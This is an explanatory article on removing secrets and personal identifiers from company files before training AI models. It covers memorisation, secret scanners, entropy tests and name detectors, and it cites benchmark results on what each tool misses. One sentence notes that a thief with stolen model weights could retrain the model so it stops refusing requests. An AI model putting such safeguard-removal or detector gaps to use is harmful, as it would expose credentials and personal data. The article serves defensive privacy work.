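# Scrubbing secrets and sensitive details from internal documents before training AI models

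## Company files as training data, and what scrubbing does to them

Scrubbing means finding sensitive content in a body of text and removing or replacing it before an AI model is trained on that text. It matters most when the text is an organisation's own internal corpus of code, chat messages, documents and logs. A language model trained to predict this text can learn passwords, details about staff and customers, and confidential methods along with the useful material. Ordinary access controls do not prevent this, because they limit who may open each file, while training combines the content of many files into one model that keeps no record of who had permission to read what.

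### Why organisations train on their own files

General-purpose models learn mainly from public text and from data that their makers license or commission. A company's internal libraries, build rules and product names are mostly absent from these sources. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. The fullest public account of doing this with company files is Google's *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), which describes a version of the Gemini model for the company's own engineers. Its internal corpus contains about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from sources that include code, reviewers' comments and the edits that answered them, design documents, an internal question-and-answer site, production logs, and timelines of what engineers searched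 for and opened. In an illustrative breakdown in the paper, documents and questions make up only 5 per cent, and most of the rest is code and records of people working on it.

In September 2025 Google randomly assigned 29,000 developers to the adapted model or to ordinary Gemini, without telling them which they had. Over seven working days the adapted model needed 23 per cent fewer rounds of conversation per request, and the code that developers accepted from it survived into final submissions about 17 per cent more often. Ordinary Gemini took many more turns to get internal build rules right. However, the adapted model scored lower on some general tests, including competitive programming. A company can also use a model without further training and have software fetch relevant documents into each prompt, a method known as retrieval. Kini and colleagues call the results of retrieval mixed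 but did not compare it with their own approach, so their trial is good evidence that training improves on the ordinary model but weaker evidence that it improves on retrieval.

The records that helped are also the most likely to hold secrets. Google reconstructs editing sessions from snapshots to capture how a developer fixed a broken build. Those snapshots could easily preserve a password that someone pasted in and deleted a minute later. Kini and colleagues mention "anonymized logs" in the last stage of training but don't describe how the logs were anonymized. Companies now also buy such records. Google won the corporate data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines with a $10 million bid, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), which draws on TIME's reporting.

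### What AI laboratories have said about their own work

Google has been open about training on its code. Google Research's earlier post, *AI in software engineering at Google*, describes training on curated logs of edits, builds, reviews and fixes. Neither account mentions research notes as training data. Google also seems to rely on keeping such models internal. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026), relaying reporting by The Information, states that the company cannot release models trained on its private code.

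In April 2026 Meta told staff in the United States that new software would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and occasionally take snapshots of their screens, to train its models, according to internal memos cited in Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). A spokesperson told LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, that models need real examples of how people use computers and that there were "safeguards in place to protect sensitive content", but did not describe the safeguards. Employees worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It then suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could access the data, including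 private conversations. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) adds that Meta has not disclosed whether it trained any model on the data.

For the other laboratories, the main evidence is the summary of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that it may use "data derived from Anthropic employees' use of internal-only model versions". This could include a good deal of engineering and research material, since staff may paste it into conversations with a model. Anthropic does not list its codebase or research notes as sources. The older documentation for the Claude 4 models, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, uses a vaguer phrase, "data we generated internally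 at Anthropic".

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company and its vendors "create data" for training and that the company filters data to reduce personal information. It doesn't mention internal code, messages or research notes. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Muse Spark, mentions staff only as people who curate and enrich data from elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI reportedly lets that version search internal documents, Slack messages and email to trace leaks. But a model can read files without having trained on them, so the report isn't evidence of training.

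It is therefore not publicly known whether Google, Meta, Anthropic or OpenAI trains on its own research notes, and none of them has published a procedure for scrubbing such notes. The absence of such notes from the European summaries is weak evidence either way, because the summaries cover models that a company places on the EU market and may never include a model for staff only. They also give little detail about the models they do cover. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from AIAL at Trinity College Dublin, found 80 summaries and listed 46 more models whose summaries it could not find. It gave the three summaries discussed above a D+ for usefulness.

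### How a model comes to memorise, and who might draw it out

Memorisation occurs when a model stores particular training content that someone can later extract. At each point in a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the penalty −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which is high when the model gave the true next token a low probability. With ordinary text, the penalty falls as the model learns general patterns, such as grammar or the conventions of a programming language. But the first ten characters of a random password don't help predict the eleventh, so the penalty can fall much only if the parameters store the password itself. Each repetition in the training data makes this more likely. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025)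 describes a direct test of this. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on emails from the energy company Enron, repeating chosen messages different numbers of times. They then gave the models the words that came before a phone number and counted a success only if the model produced the exact digits.

How much a model memorises depends partly on how it is fine-tuned. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that methods that change a model's parameters cause more memorisation than methods that only tune its prompt, and that the gap widens as models grow. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, led to much less memorisation than full fine-tuning, with almost none on a measure borrowed from plagiarism detection. But those tests used GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, and Google decided against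 LoRA because it lacks the capacity to absorb a trillion tokens. A company that wants a model to learn a lot from its files may have to use a method that also makes the model memorise more of their details.

The most immediate risk is that colleagues will see restricted information. A plan that only five people may open can surface in the answers of an assistant that thousands use, even if none of them are looking for it. If the company sells the model or uses it for customer service, outside users may see such information too. Many providers also let customers fine-tune a model, and *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how fine-tuning ChatGPT through its public interface made it reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. A thief who copies the model's parameters has the most freedom, because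 nobody logs or limits their queries and they can train the model further so that it stops refusing requests.

### The steps of a scrub

Organisations differ in their tools, but a scrub has to get through roughly the same work in the same order.

1. Collect the files. This is also the cheapest point at which to leave things out, since dropping the whole human resources mailbox requires no detector.
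2. Extract the text from PDFs, spreadsheets, screenshots and old versions of code. A text detector cannot find a password in a screenshot if nobody has turned the image into text, though a model that trains on images may still learn it.
3. Detect candidates. For credentials (strings that grant access to a system, such as passwords and keys) the tool is a secret scanner. For names it is usually named-entity recognition, software that marks people, places and organisations in text. Technical secrets have no standard tool.
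4. Decide what to do with each candidate. Some are false alarms. Others are real, but sit in a document so sensitive that the whole of it should go.
5. Remove or replace. The program can delete the item, put a placeholder such as [PERSON] in its position, or substitute a surrogate, which is a realistic invented value.
6. Check the result, normally by having people read a sample and count the residue, meaning the sensitive content that is still there.
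7. Train the model.

The order of the steps matters because each one works only on the previous step's output, and because the last step, training, is hard to undo. An engineer can't remove a secret from a model's parameters by finding and deleting a line, as they could in a file. If a secret turns up after training, the reliable remedy is to clean the corpus and train again.

Two numbers describe how well the detection step works. Suppose a batch of messages contains 50 credentials. A scanner flags 60 strings, of which 45 are credentials and 15 are harmless, such as long file identifiers. Recall is the share of the sensitive items present that the detector finds, and precision is the share of the items it flags that are truly sensitive:

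- recall = 45 / 50 = 90 per cent
- precision = 45 / 60 = 75 per cent

The five credentials that the scanner missed remain in the training data. At the same recall, a corpus with 50,000 credentials would keep 5,000 of them. It is easy to improve either precision or recall by making the other worse. A scanner that flagged every string would have perfect recall but leave nothing to train on. Most organisations should accept many false alarms when scanning for credentials, because losing a file identifier barely affects the model, while a missed live key may give someone access to a server. False alarms do more harm in research text, where they remove content that the model was supposed to learn.

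Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. A reviewer can check the 60 flagged strings in a few minutes, but measuring recall requires knowing that the batch contains 50 credentials, and somebody can know that only by reading the whole batch or planting the credentials there. Both numbers also rest on the assumption that two reviewers would agree on what counts as sensitive.

### One message, six problems

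That assumption holds for some kinds of content and not for others, as a single invented message shows. An engineer at an AI laboratory writes to a colleague:

> Heron is unblocked. Use sk-7Rq2Vd9KmT4xWb81Zc5N for the eval server until Friday. June Marsh has the old logs. The long run finally held steady at a learning rate of 2.4e-5. Don't bother with the second reward model. We gave it three weeks and it made things worse. Whoever moved over from the Zurich office in March can explain why.

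Heron is the code name of a project. The string after "Use" is an API key, a credential that lets one program call another. The learning rate, here 0.000024, sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A reward model is a second model that scores the answers of the model being trained.

A program can find the key by its format, a short prefix followed by random characters. June Marsh is harder to detect because both words have ordinary meanings, and only the surrounding words show that the engineer means a person. The message doesn't name the colleague from Zurich, but anyone with the staff directory could probably identify them. Software can recognise Heron as a project name only if it has a list of the laboratory's projects. A list would not help with the learning rate or the failed reward model. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether 2.4e-5 is a textbook setting or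 the product of months of tuning, and whether a competitor would gain anything from learning which approach to skip.

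## Passwords, keys and tokens: how secret scanners find them and what they miss

The API key is the detail in the engineer's message that software is most likely to catch. Passwords let people into a system, API keys and tokens mostly do the same for programs, and a private key lets its holder decrypt data or prove an identity. A single credential can do great damage. In 2016 attackers found an Amazon Web Services (AWS) key in code on the hosting site GitHub and used it to reach the private data of 57 million Uber users (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, *Keys on Doormats*, 2026).

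### Real credentials and their lookalikes

A string is a credential only if some server accepts it, and you can't tell that from the text alone. Company files contain many strings that look like keys but don't give access to anything. Version-control software labels each saved change to the code with a 40-character commit ID, and hashes, which are fingerprints computed from files, look similar. Documentation has sample keys, test code has fake ones, and old files have keys that the issuing service cancelled years ago.

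A string that is harmless when a document is scrubbed can also become a secret later. For over a decade, Google told developers that its API keys were safe to publish because they only identified a project for purposes such as billing. Then Gemini began accepting the same keys. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that once anyone in a project switched Gemini on, the project's old public keys could open files stored there. Leon found 2,863 such keys still working in the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, including some that belonged to Google. A careful scrub in 2022 would have left such keys in, so it is safer to remove anything shaped like a key than to remove only the keys that matter today.

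### How a scanner decides

Most scanners begin by looking for patterns. Many services give their keys a fixed shape. For example, an AWS key ID starts with AKIA, and a live secret key for the payment company Stripe starts with sk_live. A rule for such a key specifies the prefix, the permitted characters and the length, and the scanner reports every string that fits. This works well when the shape is unusual. Demir and colleagues ran the scanner TruffleHog over about 10 million websites and tested what it found. Telegram's tokens consist of a number, a colon and a key, and 186 of the 219 strings that fitted were working credentials. The GitHub rule matched 40 hexadecimal characters (digits and the letters a to f) in a row, and only 119 of the 1.9 million strings it picked up worked.

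Many credentials have no fixed format. CredData, a Samsung benchmark, contains 4,583 labelled credentials from public code. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) reports that only 7 per cent of them follow a predefined pattern such as AWS's. Another 22 per cent are private keys, which usually start with a standard header line. Passwords make up 30 per cent, and 23 per cent are random strings in no standard format.

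For random strings, scanners use entropy, which measures how evenly a string is spread over different characters. If p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c, the entropy in bits per character is

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

with the sum running over each distinct character. In "password123", the letter s fills two of the 11 places and nine other characters fill one each:

H = (2/11) × log₂(11/2) + 9 × (1/11) × log₂(11) ≈ 0.45 + 2.83 = 3.28

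The part of the engineer's key after "sk-" has 20 characters, all different, so each has a share of 1/20 and H = log₂(20) ≈ 4.32. The scanner SecretSifter has a default threshold of 3.5, according to its developer (Gorijala, 2026, *SecretSifter*). At that setting, the entropy test catches the key but misses the password. It would also miss any other password of up to 11 characters, however random, because a string of n characters can't score more than log₂(n), and log₂(11) ≈ 3.46.

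Entropy also doesn't reflect a string's meaning. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) give the example of "ThisIsAReallyLongString", which scores about 4.1, the same as a random-looking string of 47 characters. Commit IDs typically score about 3.7 and were repeatedly among the false alarms in that study.

To narrow the search, some rules report a string only if a keyword, such as the name of a service or the word "token", appears near it. SecretSifter has 134 rules that rely on format alone and 52 that also need a keyword nearby. Rules that use keywords can still produce false matches. Basak and colleagues found that TruffleHog mistook "add-a-file-using-the-" for a GitLab token because the string had a permitted length and came from the address of a GitLab help page.

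Some scanners then test the key by trying to use it. For AWS, TruffleHog sends a request that only looks up which account the key belongs to, so the test changes nothing. If the service accepts the key, the key is real. A failed check is much less conclusive, because the key may have expired, the scanner may have no test for that service, or the key may belong to an internal system that the scanner can't reach. Finally, a classifier or language model can use the surrounding text to classify the string as a real credential or an example.

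The makers of these tools worry a lot about false alarms, because programmers who get too many stop reading the warnings. A scrub can tolerate far more false alarms, so it makes sense to run several methods and remove whatever any of them flags. The live check is best used only to decide which keys to cancel first, because a scrub that removed only the keys that passed it would leave in every password and internal key it couldn't test.

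### Nine scanners in 2023

Basak and colleagues, at North Carolina State University, compared five open-source and four proprietary scanners on 818 public code repositories, including their past versions. The test set contained 97,479 strings that matched one of 761 patterns. People had labelled 15,084 of these as real secrets, but only 4,457 were distinct. The researchers therefore calculated recall, the share of secrets found, both by counting every copy in its exact place and by counting each distinct secret as found if a scanner detected it at least once in a repository.

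| Scanner | Maker | Precision | Recall, every copy | Recall, at least one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub secret scanner | GitHub | 75% | 3% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | open-source project | 46% | 86% | 88% |
| "Commercial X" | unnamed company | 25% | 22% | 48% |
| ggshield | GitGuardian | 19% | 23% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | Truffle Security | 6% | 31% | 52% |
| git-secrets | AWS Labs | 5% | 4% | 21% |
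| Repo-supervisor | open-source project | 2% | not measured | 17% |
| Whispers | open-source project | under 1% | 1% | 38% |
| SpectralOps | proprietary | under 1% | not measured | 67% |

GitHub's scanner had by far the best precision but missed most of the secrets. Its recall is 6 per cent according to the study's text, but 3 per cent according to the counts in the table (408 of 15,084 copies). The last column shows that it found 36 per cent of the distinct secrets, which is a fairer figure for scrubbing because a program can delete every copy of a string that the scanner finds once. Almost two thirds of the distinct secrets would still remain.

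Gitleaks did much better, but the test overstated how well all nine tools performed because it left out any secret that matched none of the 761 patterns. Some of the misses had simple causes. For example, ggshield skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, and those files held 1,337 of the real secrets. The tools also missed different secrets. TruffleHog found 334 distinct secrets that neither Gitleaks nor SpectralOps found, which is a good reason to run more than one tool.

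These results are out of date because the study used versions that newer releases have replaced. Some of the newer releases have their own gaps.

### The character after the key

*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, September 2026) examines whether scanners still find a key when the text around it changes. Developers tend to test a detection rule on a sample key in quotation marks, but real keys also appear in lists, web addresses and function calls, which those tests don't cover. Mishra generated artificial keys from detection rules, placed them in 12 kinds of surroundings, and ran Gitleaks 8.21.2, TruffleHog 3.82.13 and Mishra's own scanner, GitHub Autopilot, on the results.

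Gitleaks reported an AWS key in quotation marks but missed the same key between the brackets of a function call. To find out why, Mishra changed only the character that came straight after the key. Gitleaks found the key before the end of a line, a space, a quotation mark, a backtick or a semicolon. It missed it before any of these:

- a comma
- a closing round, square or curly bracket
- an angle bracket
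- an ampersand
- a forward slash
- a question mark

The cause is in Gitleaks' published rules. For six of the nine types of key it detected in the test, including AWS, Stripe and Google Cloud keys, the rule ends with a short list of characters that may follow the key, and doesn't match if any other character does. A full stop isn't on the list either, so Gitleaks will probably also miss an AWS key at the end of an ordinary sentence. The rules for GitHub and Slack tokens have no such list and worked everywhere.

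The next character did not affect TruffleHog's results, but the tool found no AWS keys when they appeared alone. An AWS credential has two parts, a key ID and a longer secret access key, and nobody can log in with the ID alone. When Mishra put the two parts together, TruffleHog found every one. This behaviour is sensible for a tool that warns programmers about usable keys, but it is riskier in a scrub, because someone may send the ID in one message and the secret access key in another, and a pipeline that scans each message separately will never scan the two together.

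Mishra's scanner missed keys that end in a hyphen. Its rules required a "word boundary" after the key, but there is no boundary between a hyphen and a closing quotation mark because neither counts as part of a word. Keys for the email service SendGrid use 64 possible characters, including the hyphen, so the scanner would miss about one in 64 of them. Mishra's first fix solved this problem but broke two rules in a different situation.

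GitHub Autopilot found all ten types of credential in the comparison, Gitleaks found eight or nine depending on how Mishra built the test keys, and TruffleHog found six. Mishra does not rank the scanners on these results. Each scanner found either every example of a type or none, so there were effectively only ten observations, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Mishra also ran TruffleHog without its live check.

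### Detectors that read the context

A language model can use the words around a string to judge whether it is a secret, which should help with passwords. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small language model that labels each token of a text as ordinary or as part of one of eight kinds of sensitive detail, including credentials. Its intended uses include preparing training corpora. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found 96.5 per cent of the credential tokens in CredData, at 75 per cent precision.

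The filter did far worse on short invented examples. Recall was 71 per cent when a phrase before the credential explained what it was, 42 per cent when the explanation came afterwards and 36 per cent when there was none. The filter also had trouble identifying exactly where a credential starts and ends, which can leave part of it in the text. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that it may miss new formats and project-specific tokens, which a company's internal systems are likely to use.

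Biringa and Kul report an even higher recall on CredData, 97.5 per cent, against 24 per cent for Gitleaks and under 1 per cent for TruffleHog. But the scanners had to find credentials in 19 million lines of code, while Biringa and Kul's classifier, built on GPT-2, sorted strings already labelled as credentials into eight types. Their result is evidence that a language model can tell a password from a private key, but little evidence of how many credentials it would find.

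Language models may be more useful for checking what another scanner has found. *Argus* (2026), by Wang, Li and colleagues at Peking University, Tencent and other institutions, describes a system that passes TruffleHog's results to agents running on GPT-4o. The agents check each key's format, read the text near it and, if that isn't enough, trace which other files use it. For example, a private key that the payment code loads is probably real. The system reached 96 per cent precision and 95 per cent recall, though on only 97 cases. When reviewers read 2,000 of TruffleHog's alerts, fewer than 3.4 per cent were genuine, so there are many false alarms to remove. However, a key that TruffleHog misses never reaches the agents, so the system can't recover it.

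Models that search for secrets on their own can flag harmless code. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), open-source models flagged calendar.MONDAY, a constant in a standard programming library, as a hard-coded secret. They also often flagged code that uses dotenv, a common way of loading secrets from a separate file.

*Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of a large model with scanners, using 194 credentials from one organisation's live web applications. Claude Opus 4.7 found 85.6 per cent of them, with 30 false alarms. Gorijala's own SecretSifter found 77.8 per cent, the most of the nine scanners tested, and TruffleHog found 36.6 per cent. Claude's high score was close to guaranteed, because Gorijala built most of the benchmark from credentials Claude had found. A more informative result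 is that human analysts found 27 credentials that Claude and all nine scanners missed.

Gorijala's test also suggests a simple improvement, which is for a company to write rules for the key formats it knows it uses. This may help more than switching to a better scanner. TruffleHog's result already includes six such rules, for formats that were common in the organisation's code. On a subset of 129 credentials that Gorijala used to isolate their effect, the rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7 per cent to 50 per cent.

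### Counting live keys in web data

Truffle Security, the maker of TruffleHog, scanned 400 terabytes from the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, which many developers use to train language models. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that the scan found 11,908 credentials that still worked, on 2.76 million pages. About 63 per cent of them appeared on more than one page, and a single key for the service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times. A model is much more likely to memorise a key repeated that often than one that appears once.

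The count covers only what passed TruffleHog's live check at the time of the scan. Leon notes that far more strings resembled secrets but were not verified. Some of these were fakes, but others may have been real credentials for systems that TruffleHog couldn't test. In a separate scan, Demir and colleagues found 557 types of credential but ran live checks on only 14. They confirmed 1,748 of about 2 million candidates and call that figure a lower bound. Many of the rejected strings for services with distinctive formats, such as Stripe and AWS, were well-formed keys that had already stopped working.

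They also criticise Truffle Security's count for missing keys that a page loads only when a browser opens it, and for including keys that their owners meant to be public. The figure of 11,908 is therefore a poor measure of the danger. It is certainly too low as a measure of what a model could memorise, because training does not distinguish between live, expired and untestable keys. Such a count probably falls even further short for an internal corpus, where many passwords belong to systems that no outside scanner can reach.

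### Chats, tickets and notebooks

Most of these tests used program code, where a key usually sits in quotation marks beside a variable with a descriptive name. People write messages and tickets more loosely, and the best measurements of scanners on such text come from tickets. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 54,148 candidate strings from GitHub issue reports, in which developers describe bugs and often paste in logs. TruffleHog found 94 per cent of the real secrets and Gitleaks 90 per cent, but about half of what each flagged was harmless. The paper's own tool, a small language model that reads 200 characters of context, had about 93 per cent precision and recall. On 178 other repositories its precision fell to 51 per cent and its recall to 87 per cent.

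Patterns alone had a precision of 6.8 per cent, so a scrub that used them would delete about 14 harmless strings for every real secret, many of them placeholders and hashes. That might well be acceptable for a scrub, but it is useless for warning people as they type. Recall was 100 per cent, but the researchers had used the same patterns to choose the candidates, so any secrets the patterns missed were not counted.

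Asking staff to check their own text is a weak alternative. Rahman and colleagues asked 50 people, half of them developers, to submit issue reports and watch for secrets. Without the tool, 66 per cent still let at least one secret through.

People also paste keys into conversations with AI systems. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) filtered a collection of these conversations for likely API keys and checked the remaining 209 conversations by hand. In 111, the keys were real, and some were still in use. This matters to any company that trains on its staff's conversations with a model, as Anthropic says it may do.

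Secrets are probably harder to find in chat than in tickets, although there is less evidence about chat. For example, a colleague might ask for a password and get the reply "heron2024". That string has no known format, and its entropy is too low to flag. The request for the password is in a different message, so a detector that reads one message at a time has no context to use. Privacy Filter found only 36 per cent of credentials in this situation. A detector should at least receive whole conversations.

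Secret scanners have hardly been tested on research notebooks, which mix code, notes and results in one file. Wang and colleagues included three notebook files in their test, and Gitleaks classified all three correctly. But the common notebook format stores code as escaped text, with a backslash before each double quotation mark. Gitleaks 8.21.2 doesn't allow a backslash after an AWS key, so it would probably miss a key in double quotation marks if it scanned the raw file. Mishra did not test escaped text but expects further faults there. Extracting the plain text before scanning, as in the second step of a scrub, should avoid the backslash problem.

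### Cancelling a key that got through

Credentials are still the easiest kind of sensitive content to deal with, because if a scanner misses a key, the service that issued it can revoke it. A model that memorised the key may still reproduce it, but the service will no longer accept it. Other sensitive details, such as June Marsh's name or the learning rate in the engineer's message, can't be revoked.

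However, someone has to know which key to revoke. Demir and colleagues found that working keys had been on public websites for an average of 12 months. After the researchers wrote to the owners, about half of the credentials were gone from the sites within two weeks, so many owners had evidently not known about the leaks. A key inside a model's parameters is far less visible than one on a web page. Scrubbing makes this worse in one respect. A company will naturally use its scanner's findings to decide which keys to revoke, so any key the scanner misses stays in the training data and is left off the revocation list.

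The service that issued a key can revoke it without the owner's help. Truffle Security thought it impractical to contact about 12,000 website owners, so it went to the most affected services, and together they revoked or replaced several thousand keys. A company issues the credentials for its own internal systems, so it can replace every one that existed when it collected the corpus, whether or not anyone noticed a leak. It can also get the list of valid keys from those systems and search the corpus for those exact strings, which avoids the problems with patterns and entropy. Both approaches miss credentials that nobody keeps a record of, such as a password that one engineer set on a test server and shared in a chat.

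Even when revocation does happen, it can't undo what an intruder did while the key worked. If a private key decrypts old backups, anyone with the key and a copy of those backups can still read them. A revoked password can also make the next one easy to guess, if its owner replaces "heron2024" with "heron2025".

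## Names and other personal identifiers: how they are detected and what is missed

A direct identifier, such as a full name, home address, phone number or passport number, points to one person by itself. An indirect identifier, such as a job title or a city, does so only in combination with other details. The only direct identifier in the engineer's message is June Marsh's name, which software finds less reliably than the API key. Keys follow a format set by the company that issues them, but names have no set format, and people shorten them, misspell them or sign with initials. Names are also harder to detect in research text because many technical terms are also people's names. Adam is a common training method and Claude is a model, so removing those terms would damage the text.

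### Patterns, checksums and scores

Presidio, an open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, is typical of programs that look for personal details. It runs a set of recognisers over the text. According to Microsoft's documentation, a recogniser can use rules, a machine learning model or both.

Rules suit structured identifiers such as card numbers. A pattern finds strings of the right length, and a checksum then rejects most of the accidental matches. The checksum for card numbers, the Luhn check, doubles every second digit counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. In the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits come to 8 + (7 × 2) = 22 and the other eight digits add 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes. Only one in ten random numbers passes. However, a real card number with one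 mistyped digit fails the check, so the tool may leave it in.

Presidio normally detects names and places with a named-entity recognition model from spaCy, a free software library. The model was trained on text in which people had marked the names, and it classifies each word partly by the words around it.

Presidio gives every match a confidence score between 0 and 1. Nearby words can raise the score, so a string of digits that might be a bank account number scores higher if "account" appears beside it. The user chooses a threshold, and Presidio drops all matches that score below it.

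In the engineer's message, Presidio would probably mark June Marsh as a person, because a capitalised pair of words before "has" looks like a name. It would mark Zurich as a place, and Friday, March and "three weeks" as dates. It might or might not mark Heron, which may be capitalised only because it starts the sentence. The learning rate fits no category. Suppose June Marsh and Zurich score 0.8 and Heron scores 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 removes the person and the city but keeps the project name, 0.3 removes all three, and 0.9 removes none of them.

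Organisations set very different thresholds. Presidio's default is 0, according to Microsoft, so it returns every match. deepset, whose software connects Presidio to other language tools, uses 0.35. Equalify, a university project that scans course materials, uses 0.85 and has switched off detection of names, places and dates because it kept flagging technical terms, company names and job titles. Doing the same for an AI laboratory's research notes, which are full of such terms, would avoid these false matches but leave the name June Marsh in the training data.

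### Clean text and messy text

In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) measured how much worse detectors perform on carelessly written text. They wrote templates for tidy sentences and messy ones, which had missing punctuation, chatty phrasing, abbreviations, typos or mixed languages. They filled the templates with invented details to make 100 tidy and 560 messy examples. The table gives recall for Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose language model that they asked to list the personal details in each example.

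| Identifier | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 97% | 95% | 73% | 78% |
| Place | 73% | 46% | 94% | 47% |
| Email address | 100% | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Phone number | 80% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| US social security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Credit card number | 90% | 70% | 100% | 54% |
| Date of birth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

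Presidio's results for names are better than one might expect, but the names came from a program that generates fake data, and the one in the published example is William Stevenson. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well Presidio detects rarer names. Its recall on real towns is probably higher than its measured recall on places, because many of the test places were invented towns, such as Salaston and Kellieborough, which no model could have seen before.

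Qwen's low figure for card numbers also understates how many it found, because it often labelled them as social security numbers. A scrub that removes both types would still have removed them. A more serious fault is that Qwen returned garbled output for 14 of the messy examples, so a program reading its answers would have removed nothing from them.

Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a detection as correct if it overlapped with the right answer and had the right type. A tool that found only "June" in the name "June Marsh" would get full credit. About a quarter of what Presidio flagged was wrong, on both tidy and messy text.

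Presidio did far worse in *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that also includes incomplete and disguised details. It found only 2 per cent of the partial mentions and 7 per cent of the disguised ones. It also found only 7 per cent of the details that the benchmark ranks as highly sensitive, while GPT-4.1 found 74 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77 per cent. The sensitivity ranking is shaky, however. Judgements of how sensitive an item is agreed 90.5 per cent of the time, but the benchmark's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 87 per cent.

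### From hospital notes to open models

Software for removing names from text has its longest history in medicine, where hospitals wanted to share patients' notes with researchers. Early systems used hand-written rules and word lists, and by 2017 researchers were using neural networks on the same task. Federal privacy rules in the United States give hospitals a list of 18 kinds of identifier whose removal is enough in most cases, but a company has to draw up its own list.

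AI companies have recently released detectors that anyone can download. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which also looks for credentials, found 98 per cent of the tokens in personal details and secrets on its main benchmark, a large collection of invented text called PII-Masking-300k. Its precision was 94 per cent. De Bourcy and colleagues also tested it on SPY, a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions, where recall fell to 79.5 per cent and precision to 41 per cent. Unusual account numbers caused some of the misses. Precision was low partly because SPY counts only details about the person asking the question, so other people's names were scored as errors even when the filter identified them correctly.

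The short invented examples that tested the filter on credentials, with and without an explanation nearby, also covered personal details.

| Identifier | Recall, explanation before | Recall, explanation after | Recall, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Email address | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Date | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Home address | 41% | 37% | 21% |

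Detection without context works well for names but not for phone numbers, even though phone numbers seem more regular. "Ben Morgan" looks like a name wherever it appears, while a phone number on its own is only a string of digits. As with passwords, this matters most in chat, where the text explaining what the digits are may be in someone else's message.

NVIDIA and the company Fastino have released detectors from the GLiNER family, which lets users name the kinds of detail they want to find. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared both with Privacy Filter and with a smaller detector that they built at Cisco. They first ran the four detectors on 100,000 real chatbot conversations and set each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged any given type of identifier in at most 0.1 per cent of the conversations. At these strict thresholds, all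 four found at least 98 per cent of the email addresses in two benchmarks. On the harder benchmark, AI4Privacy, they found between 81 and 95 per cent of phone numbers, and the three that cover tax numbers found between 40 and 85 per cent of those. Scrubbing could use looser thresholds, which would miss fewer identifiers but raise more false alarms.

Cisco's detector did best in most of the comparisons, but it would be a poor choice as the only tool for an internal corpus because it covers only 12 kinds of structured identifier and does not cover names. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, likewise found that different methods suited different kinds of identifier. Their system uses rules for structured items such as Russian tax and company numbers, and these rules scored between 88 and 100 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall. A model trained specially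 for the task did best on names and usernames in SPY.

### Nicknames, other languages and code

De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, names that follow regional conventions, and initials, and that people whose names were rare in the training data face a higher risk. Their model card gives no figures for different groups of names, so a company can't tell from it whether the filter protects its staff equally.

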